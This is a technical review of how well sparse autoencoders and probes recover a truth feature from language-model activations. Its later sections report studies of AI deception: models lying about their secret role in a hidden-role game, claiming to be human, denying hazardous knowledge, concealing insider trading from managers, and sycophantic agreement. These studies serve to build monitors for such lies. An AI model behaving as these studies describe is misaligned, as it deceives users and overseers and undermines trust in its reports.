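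Adding a component of size 100 to the worked example has a similar effect. TopK now keeps the components of size 100, 8, 6 and 5, which account for 10,125/10,142 of the squared length. The score rises from 99.3% to 99.8%, even though the SAE now drops the component of size 4 as well as truth. These two components make up 12% of the squared length when the largest component is excluded.

Massive activations can also use up the limited number of latents that TopK allows to be active. TopK doesn't penalise large latent values, so several latents that point partly along the dominant direction can reconstruct it as well as a single aligned one, if their components in other directions cancel out. In SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents on tokens with massive activations were partly aligned in this way, and their directions differed between training runs.

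Delisle and Tan tried to fix this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the unexplained variance in the rest of the activations by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models. However, when they trained classifiers on 20 latents to predict sentiment, news topic or emotion, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Massive activations therefore make some SAEs look much better than they are, but there is little sign that they make particular concepts hard to read from the latents.

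The distortion also varies among released SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the reported share, but for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, it was only 1.02–1.05 times the reported share.

Another common test feeds the reconstructions back into the model and measures how well it still predicts text. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses such a test to derive an upper bound on the original model's prediction loss. This kind of test also averages over all tokens, so a good result doesn't show that the reconstructions preserve any particular concept.

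### Rare statements

The training loss is an average over tokens, so a feature's effect on it depends on how often the feature occurs as well as its size. Most tokens in ordinary text don't complete a statement that the model could judge true or false. If one token in a hundred did, and truth made up 1/142 of the activation's squared length on those tokens, leaving out truth would lose about 0.007% of the total squared length. A latent for almost any common feature would reduce the loss by more.

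Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic activations to test how the rarity of features affects whether SAEs recover them. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents, and the average number active matched the average number of features in an activation. When some features were far rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a third type recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. The features that each type recovered were mostly the most frequent ones.

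Rarity isn't the only reason SAEs miss features. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, but BatchTopK recovered only 3. The rule for choosing active latents can therefore determine whether an SAE finds the features. Explained variance is a poor check for this, since BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance. In a separate test on real activations, SAEs with parts held at or near random values explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones.

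Training an SAE on text full of factual statements would presumably help with rarity, but choosing that text means deciding in advance which concept to look for. Using an SAE on text unlike its training data may cause further problems. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. An SAE trained on GPT-2's activations for English web text satisfied these conditions on that kind of text for all 14 million pairs of latents tested, but violated some of them on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. It violated none on English Wikipedia, so the effect on simple English statements may be small.

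Dorrell's theory, which covers dictionaries with an L1 penalty but not TopK, also describes what an optimal dictionary can leave in the reconstruction error. The dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while each existing latent is inactive. Truth meets this condition for most latents. For example, statements that don't activate a latent for cities can still be true or false. A latent that fired on every factual statement would be an exception, because truth would vary only while that latent was active. In that case, if true statements outnumber false ones in the training text, the theory predicts that training would mix part of the truth direction into the latent.

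### A property with two sides

In the worked example, true statements have a component of +1 along the truth direction and false ones have −1, while text that makes no claim might be near 0. Latents can't be negative, so a single latent can add the truth direction to a reconstruction but not subtract it. Reconstructing both values takes two latents with opposite decoder directions, one for true statements and one for false ones.

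Dorrell proves that this is the best solution for a single quantity under an L1 penalty. If the quantity takes its lowest value more than half the time, one latent is enough, since the decoder's offset can represent that value. Otherwise, the best solution is a pair of opposite latents. Truth would need a pair, because only false statements take its lowest value.

Real SAEs learn such pairs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder weights are nearly opposite to their own. The pattern holds for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Gemma. Having two sides therefore doesn't in itself stop an SAE from learning a feature, but the SAE has to use two latents, one for each side.

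An SAE may also learn only one latent for two features that point in opposite directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy SAE in which this happened. The latent's decoder direction matched both features almost perfectly, apart from the sign, but the latent fired on every example of one feature and on none of the other. If this happened with truth, a latent for falsehood would line up with the truth direction, apart from the sign, but be inactive on every true statement. It could still classify a dataset that contains only true and false statements, but in ordinary text it couldn't distinguish a true statement from a sentence that makes no claim.

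If the dataset contains only statements, truth may also occur too often for a sparse code, because either the latent for true statements or the one for false statements must be active every time. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simplified SAE without offsets or a penalty generally recovers the underlying features only if they are so rare that hardly any two occur together. Otherwise, some of them shrink or vanish.

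One of their examples has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart and strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The activation is about (0.17, 0.30), but the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, which gives the reconstruction (0, 0.30). The reconstruction loses the activation's first entry, which was positive because the second feature was stronger than the third. A probe could still read which of the two was stronger from the activation, but not from the latents.

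The result applies reasonably well to truth, because a statement's activation also reflects its topic, grammar and wording. But the dense latents in Gemma and GPT-2 show that SAEs can learn features that are present on a large share of tokens, so truth's presence in most statements is unlikely to explain on its own why an SAE would leave it out.

### Splitting and absorption

Information about truth can also be spread across several latents instead of having its own. As dictionaries grow, a general latent often splits into several specific ones. For example, a latent for mathematics may be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L".

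Truth might split by topic, polarity or both, since Ying and colleagues found truth directions specific to certain domains. Suppose a dataset covers six topics equally and each topic has its own latent, which fires on all true statements about that topic and on nothing else. The best single latent separates one-sixth of the true statements from the false ones and ties on the rest. Its AUROC is

1/6 + (5/6 × 1/2) = 0.58.

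A classifier that adds up all six latents scores 1.0. The information about truth is complete in both cases, and the gap comes entirely from using only one latent. A classifier trained on labels can learn to combine the latents. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) asks a model whether a claim is factually correct and records the SAE's latents just before the model answers. It then fits a logistic regression to these latents, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero, and uses the weights as the truth direction.

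Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains but stops firing in some of the cases it should cover. It happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with s". Suppose these two features have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Representing both with separate latents takes two active latents, each with value 1. An SAE can instead give the "short" latent a decoder direction halfway between the two features, activate it with value 1.41, and switch off the "starts with s" latent whenever the word is "short". Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second uses one active latent instead of two and reduces the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41.

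Chanin and colleagues found this in one of Gemma-2-2B's SAEs. Its latent for words starting with "s" did well overall, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of words starting with "s" on which it fires.) But it did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent was only weakly aligned with the probe trained on labels for "s", with a cosine of 0.12, but it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent normally did. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction, setting it to zero had little effect.

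They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. In Dorrell's theory, absorption is a property of the optimal dictionary, so more training would not remove it. A dictionary isn't optimal if one latent turns on only while another is active, and either splitting or absorption can fix that.

Latents for familiar facts, such as the association between Paris and France, might absorb the truth direction. A general truth latent could then be inactive on some of the best-known true statements. This is speculative, but it is a reason to test candidate truth latents on common facts as well as obscure ones, since a high average score could hide a consistent set of missed cases.

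### Latents that mix features

Absorption occurs when the dictionary has latents for both features. If it has room for only one of them, training can mix the two, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. They contrast it with absorption:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Features with their own latent | both | one |
| Cause | pressure towards few active latents | pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
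| Requirement | one feature implies the other | any correlation between the features |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | worse | better |

One of their toy examples shows why mixing reduces the loss. It has two features, labeled here for illustration as "this is a factual statement" and "this is a true statement". The second occurs only with the first. Both have size 1, and they are at right angles to each other. The first occurs alone in 30% of activations, both occur together in 10%, and the remaining activations are zero. The SAE has a single latent and uses the same direction, of length 1, to read activations and rebuild them.

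If the latent points exactly along the first feature, the average squared error is 0.100, all of it from the missing second feature. The error is smallest, at 0.070, when the latent points along (0.96, 0.29). The latent then takes the value 0.96 on statements that aren't true and 1.25 on those that are. It carries some information about truth, but anyone who looked at what makes it fire would call it a latent for factual statements. With realistic noise, the difference of 0.29 would be easy to miss.

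When two features rarely occur together and the SAE has no latent for one of them, hedging adds a negative amount of the missing feature to the other's latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso also measured hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B by adding latents to a trained SAE and checking whether the old latents moved along the new directions. The effect was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer and was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. They suspect hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than labelled probes, though they didn't test that link directly.

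Allowing too few active latents has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a synthetic model in which 11 of 50 features were active on average, and trained an SAE limited to 5 active latents. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE made from the true features under the same limit, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one. In a smaller model with an average of 2 active features, they initialised an SAE with the true features and allowed it an average of 1.8 active latents, but training still moved it away from the true features.

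An SAE with too many active latents also mixed features but kept many correct latents, while one with too few mixed features in every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. They base this on a measure of how much the decoder directions overlap with one another or with the training activations. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen by this measure was about the same as the L0 at which classifiers trained on a few latents did best. The L0 is also too low in the worked example at the start of this section, which has five components when TopK keeps only four. If truth were correlated with one of those four, training might mix part of it into that component's latent instead of dropping it entirely.

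### When the true features are known

These failures suggest that an SAE can miss a feature the model has. On real activations, however, a gap between the SAE's features and a labelled probe could also mean that the model has no truth feature and the probe relies on other cues. Inspecting the SAE can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows which features a language model actually has.

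*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids the problem by using synthetic activations. These are built from 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, and on average 34 features are active at a time. Some features are correlated, most belong to hierarchies, and some are much rarer than others. Each activation is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a fixed offset, so every feature is linear by construction.

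They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations. They then matched each latent to the feature whose direction was closest to its own and tested whether the latent fired when the feature was present. The best type had an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same kind of activations averaged 0.974.

Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct activations from the first part of their dictionary alone as well as from all of it, were the best at detecting features, even though their reconstructions were relatively poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active latents one at a time, had the best reconstructions but were poor at detecting features.

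Since all the features existed and were linear, the gap must have come from how the SAEs learned and read them. A similar gap for truth is therefore weak evidence that a language model lacks a truth feature or stores it non-linearly. The matching also used the features' actual directions, which nobody has for a real model, so a researcher searching without labels would find it harder to identify the right latent.

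The comparison isn't exact. The average for logistic regression covers the 4,096 most frequent features, which may not be the ones the latents matched. Logistic regression also learned its cut-off from labels, whereas a latent counted as firing whenever its value was above zero, so part of the gap may come from badly placed cut-offs. The SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which encourages hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this as realistic because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They acknowledge that real features may not all be linear and may depend on each other in ways the synthetic data don't reproduce.

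## Probes trained on sparse-autoencoder latents

If a single SAE latent poorly separates true from false statements, the SAE may have lost the information or spread it over many latents, or the researcher may have picked the wrong latent. Probes trained on labelled data can help distinguish these cases. In the experiments so far, latents perform worst relative to raw activations when a researcher relies on one latent, or chooses latents using one kind of text and applies them to another.

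### Five places to put a probe

A researcher with labelled statements can train a linear probe on any of the following:

1. the raw activation x
2. the SAE's reconstruction x̂
3. all the latents z
4. k latents chosen with the labels
5. the single latent that best predicts the labels

All five use labels, even the last, where labels choose the latent. (The next section covers latents chosen by their descriptions.)

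Two examples from the previous section show what the comparison can reveal. In one, the SAE left truth out of its code altogether. In the other, it split truth over six latents, one per topic. With enough training data, the AUROCs would be:

| Probe on | Truth left out | Truth split over six latents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reconstruction | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| All latents | 0.5 | 1.0 |
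| Three latents | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Best single latent | 0.5 | 0.58 |

If a probe does worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activation, the SAE failed to rebuild something the probe was using. If a probe does worse on a few latents than on all of them, the information is spread across many latents or the researcher chose the wrong few. The best single latent does poorly in either case.

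With unlimited data, a linear probe on all latents can't do worse than one on the reconstruction. Since x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec, a probe with weights w gives the reconstruction the score

w · x̂ = (W_decᵀw) · z + w · b_dec.

The last term is the same for every statement, so a probe on the latents with weights W_decᵀw ranks all statements in the same order. Other weights may do better.

A linear probe on SAE latents can even outperform one on the raw activation. For example, an activation might have two entries. The first is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and the second is +1 if the city is in the country named and −1 if it isn't. True statements are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the entries has an AUROC above 0.5. But an SAE could have one latent that is 1 only at (1, 1) and another that is 1 only at (−1, −1),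 with both 0 elsewhere. Their sum is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The SAE computes the latents from the activation, so they contain no new information, but they can put the existing information in a form that a linear probe can use.

Probes could score equally well on activations and SAE latents even if the SAE lost some information, because it might also have made the rest easier to read.

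### Why few examples favour the activation

When labels are scarce, a probe on the reconstruction can instead outperform a probe on the latents, which has to learn a separate weight for each latent. Suppose the six topic latents have decoder directions that are each part truth and part topic, and the labelled statements cover only two topics. The other four latents never fire in training, so a regularised probe on the latents leaves their weights at zero and gives true and false statements about those topics the same score. With a probe on the reconstruction, the weights learned from two topics also raise the scores of true statements about the other four, because all six decoder directions share the truth part.

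A large dictionary also contains many latents that match the labels by luck. Take 20 labelled statements, half of them true, and 10,000 latents that each fire on three of the 20 regardless of truth. The chance that all three are true is

10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.105,

so about 1,050 of these latents will fire only on true statements. Choosing a few latents before training the probe limits how many weights it can misuse, but the choice itself can pick up the same lucky matches.

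### A comparison on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes work better when trained on SAE latents. The researchers expected an advantage when labels are scarce or unreliable, since a probe that starts from meaningful latents should have less to learn. They collected 113 yes-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text.

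Each probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples. This selection rule favours latents with large values. For example, a latent that averages 30 on true statements and 25 on false ones, with a lot of scatter, ranks above one that is always 2 on true statements and 0 on false ones, even though the second separates them perfectly. On a task about whether a text contains the phrase "living room", the top eight latents had individual AUROCs ranging from 0.67 to 1.0.

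With many SAEs and many tasks, some SAE probe will beat the other methods on some task by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a researcher who trains several methods, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and then measures it on test data. The researcher started with five methods that use raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. When SAE probes were added to the options, one of them won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. This can happen because the method that scores best on validation data may do worse on test data.

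They also tried four more difficult conditions:

- With 2 to 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes brought no average improvement. The researcher often chose one when examples were very scarce, but mostly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the rules broke ties in favour of SAEs.
- With positive examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data, there was again no average improvement.
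- With up to half the training labels flipped, an SAE probe had no average advantage over logistic regression on raw activations.
- When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, though they didn't repeat the last test on it.

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because the raw-activation methods did best there. This may have favoured those methods, since some concepts may have cleaner latents at other layers. They also acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help only a little with this kind of task. The study is therefore better evidence about how useful SAEs are for classification than about whether their latents match features in the model.

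The best settings suggest that information is often spread over many latents. On almost every dataset, performance kept rising as the probe used more latents, up to 512. SAEs with more active latents per token also gave better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. Newer types of SAE gave no statistically significant improvement.

### When the labels are wrong

Latents seemed to have an advantage on one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including some labeled grammatical. The researchers had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority answer as the correct label. About 25% of the original labels differed from it.

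Of the three classifiers, the single latent did best on sentences whose original labels seemed to be wrong, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression on the raw activations. This makes sense, because a latent learned without labels can't learn labelling errors. However, all three had about the same accuracy on the full set of sentences, so the latent must have done worse than the other two on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression could also find many of the mislabelled sentences.

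### The datasets about truth

Several of the 113 datasets involve truth or something close to it. Kantamneni and colleagues give exact scores for a random sample of them, including datasets on physical common sense (whether a suggested method would work), general common sense, and moral judgement. The table below shows the best of six SAE probes, each using 128 latents. Choosing the best probe by its test score slightly overstates how well the SAE probes perform.

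| Dataset | Raw activation, last token | Best SAE probe | Raw activations, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| General common sense | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.697 |
| Moral judgement | 0.833 | 0.794 | 0.860 |

The SAE probes scored 0.03 and 0.04 lower than the last-token probe on two datasets and 0.01 higher on the third. These differences are small next to the 0.20 that Vicidomini's label-free axis lost on mixed facts, although the models and data differ. Allowing more active latents helped here too, raising the best SAE probe score on physical common sense from 0.836 with an average of 68 active latents per token to 0.854 with 408.

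A dataset of fake and real news is less informative. All the probes scored about 1.0, and a single latent whose description mentions conspiracy theories scored 0.968. Subject matter and style are probably enough to identify the fake articles.

### Latents that don't transfer

In the "living room" task, one latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated them into French. It fired on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. They also removed latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant, which raised the AUROC on new text by 0.02 to 0.05 in two tasks. The change of text had lowered it by much more, so the main problem was that relevant latents were too narrow.

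Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied transfer for a more abstract property, answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from the information given. Working with Gemma 2, they used 2,000 questions about short passages to select individual latents. On new questions of the same kind, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for a linear probe on the raw activations.

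They then tested the same latents and probes on four other datasets. At layer 31, the results were uneven:

- On similar questions from another source, a few latents matched the linear probe.
- On equations where a variable might be undefined, several latents and the probe did well.
- On questions about people who might or might not be celebrities, some latents did fairly well and the probe did badly.
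- On yes-no questions about a passage, the latents did badly.

The SAE often contained better latents than the ones Heindrich and colleagues had chosen. At layer 20, they found good latents for yes-no questions, equations and celebrities when they searched on those datasets directly, but these weren't the ones that did best on the original questions. So part of the poor transfer came from how they selected latents rather than from information missing in the SAE. Combining latents improved accuracy on the original kind of question, but didn't beat the best single latent on the others.

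The same could happen with truth if an SAE has separate latents for geography and arithmetic, because a search on statements about cities would return only the geography latents.

Selection can also include latents that match the labels only by chance. To filter these out, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapted a statistical check that creates an artificial copy of each latent. The copies preserve the correlations among latents but add no information about the labels. A latent passes only if a classifier gives it clearly more weight than its copy. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews with a very small model, 129 of the 512 most active latents passed, at a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to 10%. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can also fail because other latents carry the same information.

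### Reading every token

Most of the results so far use only the last token's activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found better results for SAEs using all the tokens. They worked at OpenAI with a version of ChatGPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text (max-pooling), chose 1,000 latents by difference of means, and trained a logistic regression on them.

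One task was to predict whether the model had answered a factual question correctly, using SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. The SAE probe did better than a last-token probe on the raw activations, as it did for detecting harassment and violence. Both kinds of probe did much better than asking the model whether its answer was correct.

However, this task may not require a probe to evaluate the answer. Tillman and Mossing kept only questions for which five sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, so every answer to a given question had the same label. A probe could therefore do well by recognising which questions the model tends to answer correctly. This would still help catch wrong answers, but it differs from representing whether a particular answer is true.

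The SAE probe also reads all tokens, while the raw-activation probe reads only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE. Max-pooling the raw activations doesn't fix this, because taking the highest value of each entry can destroy information that lies along a direction, and it made the raw probes worse. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better baseline, which learns one direction to weight the tokens and another to score them. Max-pooling had raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when this baseline was included. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from reading more tokens. Tillman and Mossing didn't test such a baseline, so their results don't show how much the SAE itself contributed.

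Max-pooling could also hurt performance. On film reviews, the SAE probe did worse than last-token probes when there were few training examples, probably because the last token already held most of the information about sentiment. The SAE's encoder computes a value for each latent, and the SAE then sets most of these values to zero. A last-token probe on the values before this step did almost as well as the raw-activation probe. Each value is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so with enough of them a probe can recover almost any linear score on the activation. The result fits Tillman and Mossing's view that keeping only 64 latents per token destroys some information.

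The transfer tests covered only harassment and violence, between English and other languages and between conversations and other text. SAE probes transferred worse than raw last-token probes in two of four cases. An alternative was to ask the model about the property being classified and probe its activations at the end of the question. This worked at least as well as the SAE probes, needed fewer labels and usually transferred better, but it takes extra computation for every text.

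Researchers at Google DeepMind also reported negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks in 2025. According to Tillman and Mossing, who cite the work as Smith and colleagues, SAE methods rarely beat the best alternative across a range of datasets and transferred worse to new kinds of text. They found little or no benefit without max-pooling. These results agree with those of Kantamneni and colleagues but concern classification in general rather than truth.

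### Deception in Gemma-2-27B

The most direct comparison between raw activations and a full set of latents concerns deception. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used Gemma-2-27B and an SAE with 131,072 latents, both read at layer 31. They trained the same types of probe on each, using 1,000 examples that included fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie:

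- The model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- The model knows the user's gender but denies it.
- The model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context.
- The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

They also estimated how well a probe could do if trained on labels from the test set. They asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and read the activation at the end. They then trained a logistic regression on half of each test set and tested it on the other half.

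| Kind of lie | Raw, trained on other lies | Latents, trained on other lies | Raw, same dataset | Latents, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| User's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong multiple-choice answer | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The transfer results are weak evidence of what the SAE preserves. Most scores are near or below 0.5 for both kinds of probe, and two probes that don't work can easily have similar scores. At 0.35 and 0.31, both probes have the sign reversed, so the drop between them isn't a loss of information.

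The results within each dataset are more useful. Probes on the latents never score more than 0.03 lower, and they score slightly higher on one dataset. This is evidence that SAEs don't generally discard such information, at least when a probe can combine all the latents. It doesn't show that the information has its own latent or that anyone could find it without labels.

In Moustafa and colleagues' AUROC results, the largest gain from using SAE latents is from 0.53 to 0.63, for a difference-of-means probe on the model's false claims about itself. Gains on the two kinds of lie told in harmful contexts are at most 0.01, although they say the latents helped mainly with these. They did no significance tests, so small differences in either direction may be noise.

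### Which comparisons are missing

The table groups these results by where the probe reads. Numbers are AUROCs, except those for answerability. "None" means that no study in this section reports that comparison.

| Probe on | Truth and common sense | Correctness of the model's answers | Deception, same dataset | Answerability (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 0.70–0.89 | better than asking the model | 0.61–0.92 | about 0.9 |
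| Reconstruction | none | none | none | none |
| All latents | trained, but scored on sycophancy | none | 0.61–0.92 | none |
| k latents, chosen with labels | 0.71–0.85 | better than raw, with max-pooling | none | better than one latent |
| Best single latent | shown only as curves | none | none | about 0.8 |

The first column uses the physical and general common-sense datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. They also plot performance against the number of latents, starting from one, but list single-latent scores mainly for other tasks.

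The probe on all latents in that column comes from *The Hypocrisy Gap*, which trains it on true and false claims. It then compares the probe's score for a true claim under a neutral question with its score for the model's explanation under pressure from a user. A large drop should indicate that the model is agreeing with something it treats as false. The drop predicted sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.73 for a small Gemma model, 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 for a small Qwen model. These scores depend on how the model behaves under pressure as well as on how well the latents capture truth. The main baseline is the probabilities of the model's possible verdicts, not a probe on raw activations, so the comparison doesn't measure what the SAE loses.

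The table has no row for probes trained on the reconstruction, and this is the most important omission for explaining the gaps between probes on latents and probes on raw activations. On physical common sense, a probe on 128 latents scores 0.03 below one on the raw activation. This difference could come partly from the reconstruction error, partly from information in the other latents, and partly from the rule for choosing the 128. Training probes on the reconstruction, the reconstruction error and all the latents, using the same statements, would help separate these causes.

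## Latents chosen by their descriptions instead of by labels

A common way to find a latent for truth without labels is to search written descriptions of the tens of thousands of latents for words such as "truth", "lie" or "deception". Each description summarises the text that makes a latent fire, so the search tends to find latents for text about lying. These latents may stay inactive when the model itself lies.

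### How a latent gets its description

A language model usually writes the descriptions, in a process with three steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE on a large collection of ordinary text, and record each latent's value at every token.
2. For each latent, keep the passages where its value was highest.
3. Show these passages to a second language model, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.

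Some researchers also check the description by asking a model to use it to predict where the latent will activate in new text. Websites such as Neuronpedia publish the descriptions, so anyone can search them by keyword.

This process needs no true/false labels, but it makes a truth latent hard to recognise. Suppose a latent fires on all statements about geography, and 95% of such statements in the text collection are true. If the researcher keeps the top 20 passages, the chance that all 20 are true is

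0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A latent that fires only on true statements about geography would also produce 20 true passages. The second model is given much the same list for either latent, so it would probably describe both as "geography". To tell them apart, it would need false statements on which only one of them fires, and the top passages may include none.

### Text about lying and text that lies

Descriptions of deception have a further problem, because a text can be about lying without being a lie, and the other way round:

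| Text | About lying | A lie |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter writes, "She lied to the police about the money." | yes | no |
| The thief says, "I never touched the money." | no | yes |

A latent for the topic of lying activates on the first text. The passages that activate it most strongly share words such as "lied", "fraud" and "betrayed", so its description will probably mention deception.

A latent for actual lies would fire on the second text, and also on false advertisements and fraudulent emails. These passages share little wording, and the second model often can't identify a false claim from a short passage, so it might describe the latent as "denials" or "sales language". A search for "deception" would then return the first latent and miss the second.

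The first latent could still detect lies if it also fired when the model lied. Whether it does is an empirical question.

### A game of hidden roles

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an adaptation of the board game Secret Hitler. The model reads an invented transcript in which it is secretly the Fascist Leader and will win if the other players elect it president. In round six, two players ask which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. The model lies if it says it is a Liberal. All 38 models lied at least once, though the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10.

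The researchers measured latents described as relating to deception in only one of these models, Gemma 2. They searched the descriptions for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood", and checked whether the latents fired when the model lied:

| Latent | Description | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | mostly inactive |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | mostly inactive |
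| 6442 | deception and manipulation | mostly inactive |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | mostly inactive |
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | reliably active |

The first four were also inactive on selected examples from another study, in which a simulated stock trader hides insider trading from its managers.

DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many transcripts they used for this test, and they describe the work as a pilot done without a computing budget. They also didn't include a comparison with honest speeches in the same game, which matters most for the secrecy latent. Because the game is about secret roles and hidden agendas, that latent might fire just as strongly on an honest speech. Its AUROC for lying would then be 0.5, the same as for a latent that never fires.

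The researchers also didn't train a probe on the same speeches, so the result doesn't show whether the activations contained information about lying that the five latents missed. They acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about spontaneous deception, because the prompt told the model to play "ruthlessly to win".

It is somewhat surprising that the latents were inactive, even if they detect only the topic of lying, because the game's rules mention deception several times. If the test covered the rules as well as the model's speech, the latents' descriptions may be inaccurate. If it covered only the speech, the result is consistent with the latents detecting discussion of lying rather than lying itself.

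The researchers also tried to prevent lying in Llama 3.3 70B by changing the values of more than 100 hand-picked latents, including ones described as related to deception, identity and concealment. They used a version of the game with snails and slugs to avoid political associations. The model generally still lied when deception latents were turned all the way down or up, although the same method could stop it from mentioning bananas.

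There were exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. Turning up a latent described as "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had otherwise been honest, so at least one description was related to its latent's effect.

In a separate experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the descriptions and compared all the latents on 149 prompts about insider trading. Prompts that led Llama to make the trade formed different clusters from those it refused. However, the latents that differed most had descriptions such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", so the clusters may reflect the subject of the text. Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it.

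### A latent that picks correct answers

A forum post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, describes individual latents that seem to track whether an answer is correct. The researchers computed a sycophancy vector for Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, from the difference in activations between sycophantic and other answers to multiple-choice questions. They then approximated this vector as a weighted sum of a few latents' decoder directions.

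They tested one of these latents on MMLU, the exam benchmark. For each question, they added each of the four answer letters in turn, ran the model, and chose the letter that gave the latent its highest value. According to the post's summary, this method picked the correct answer 56.1% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model itself. Three other latents did equally well.

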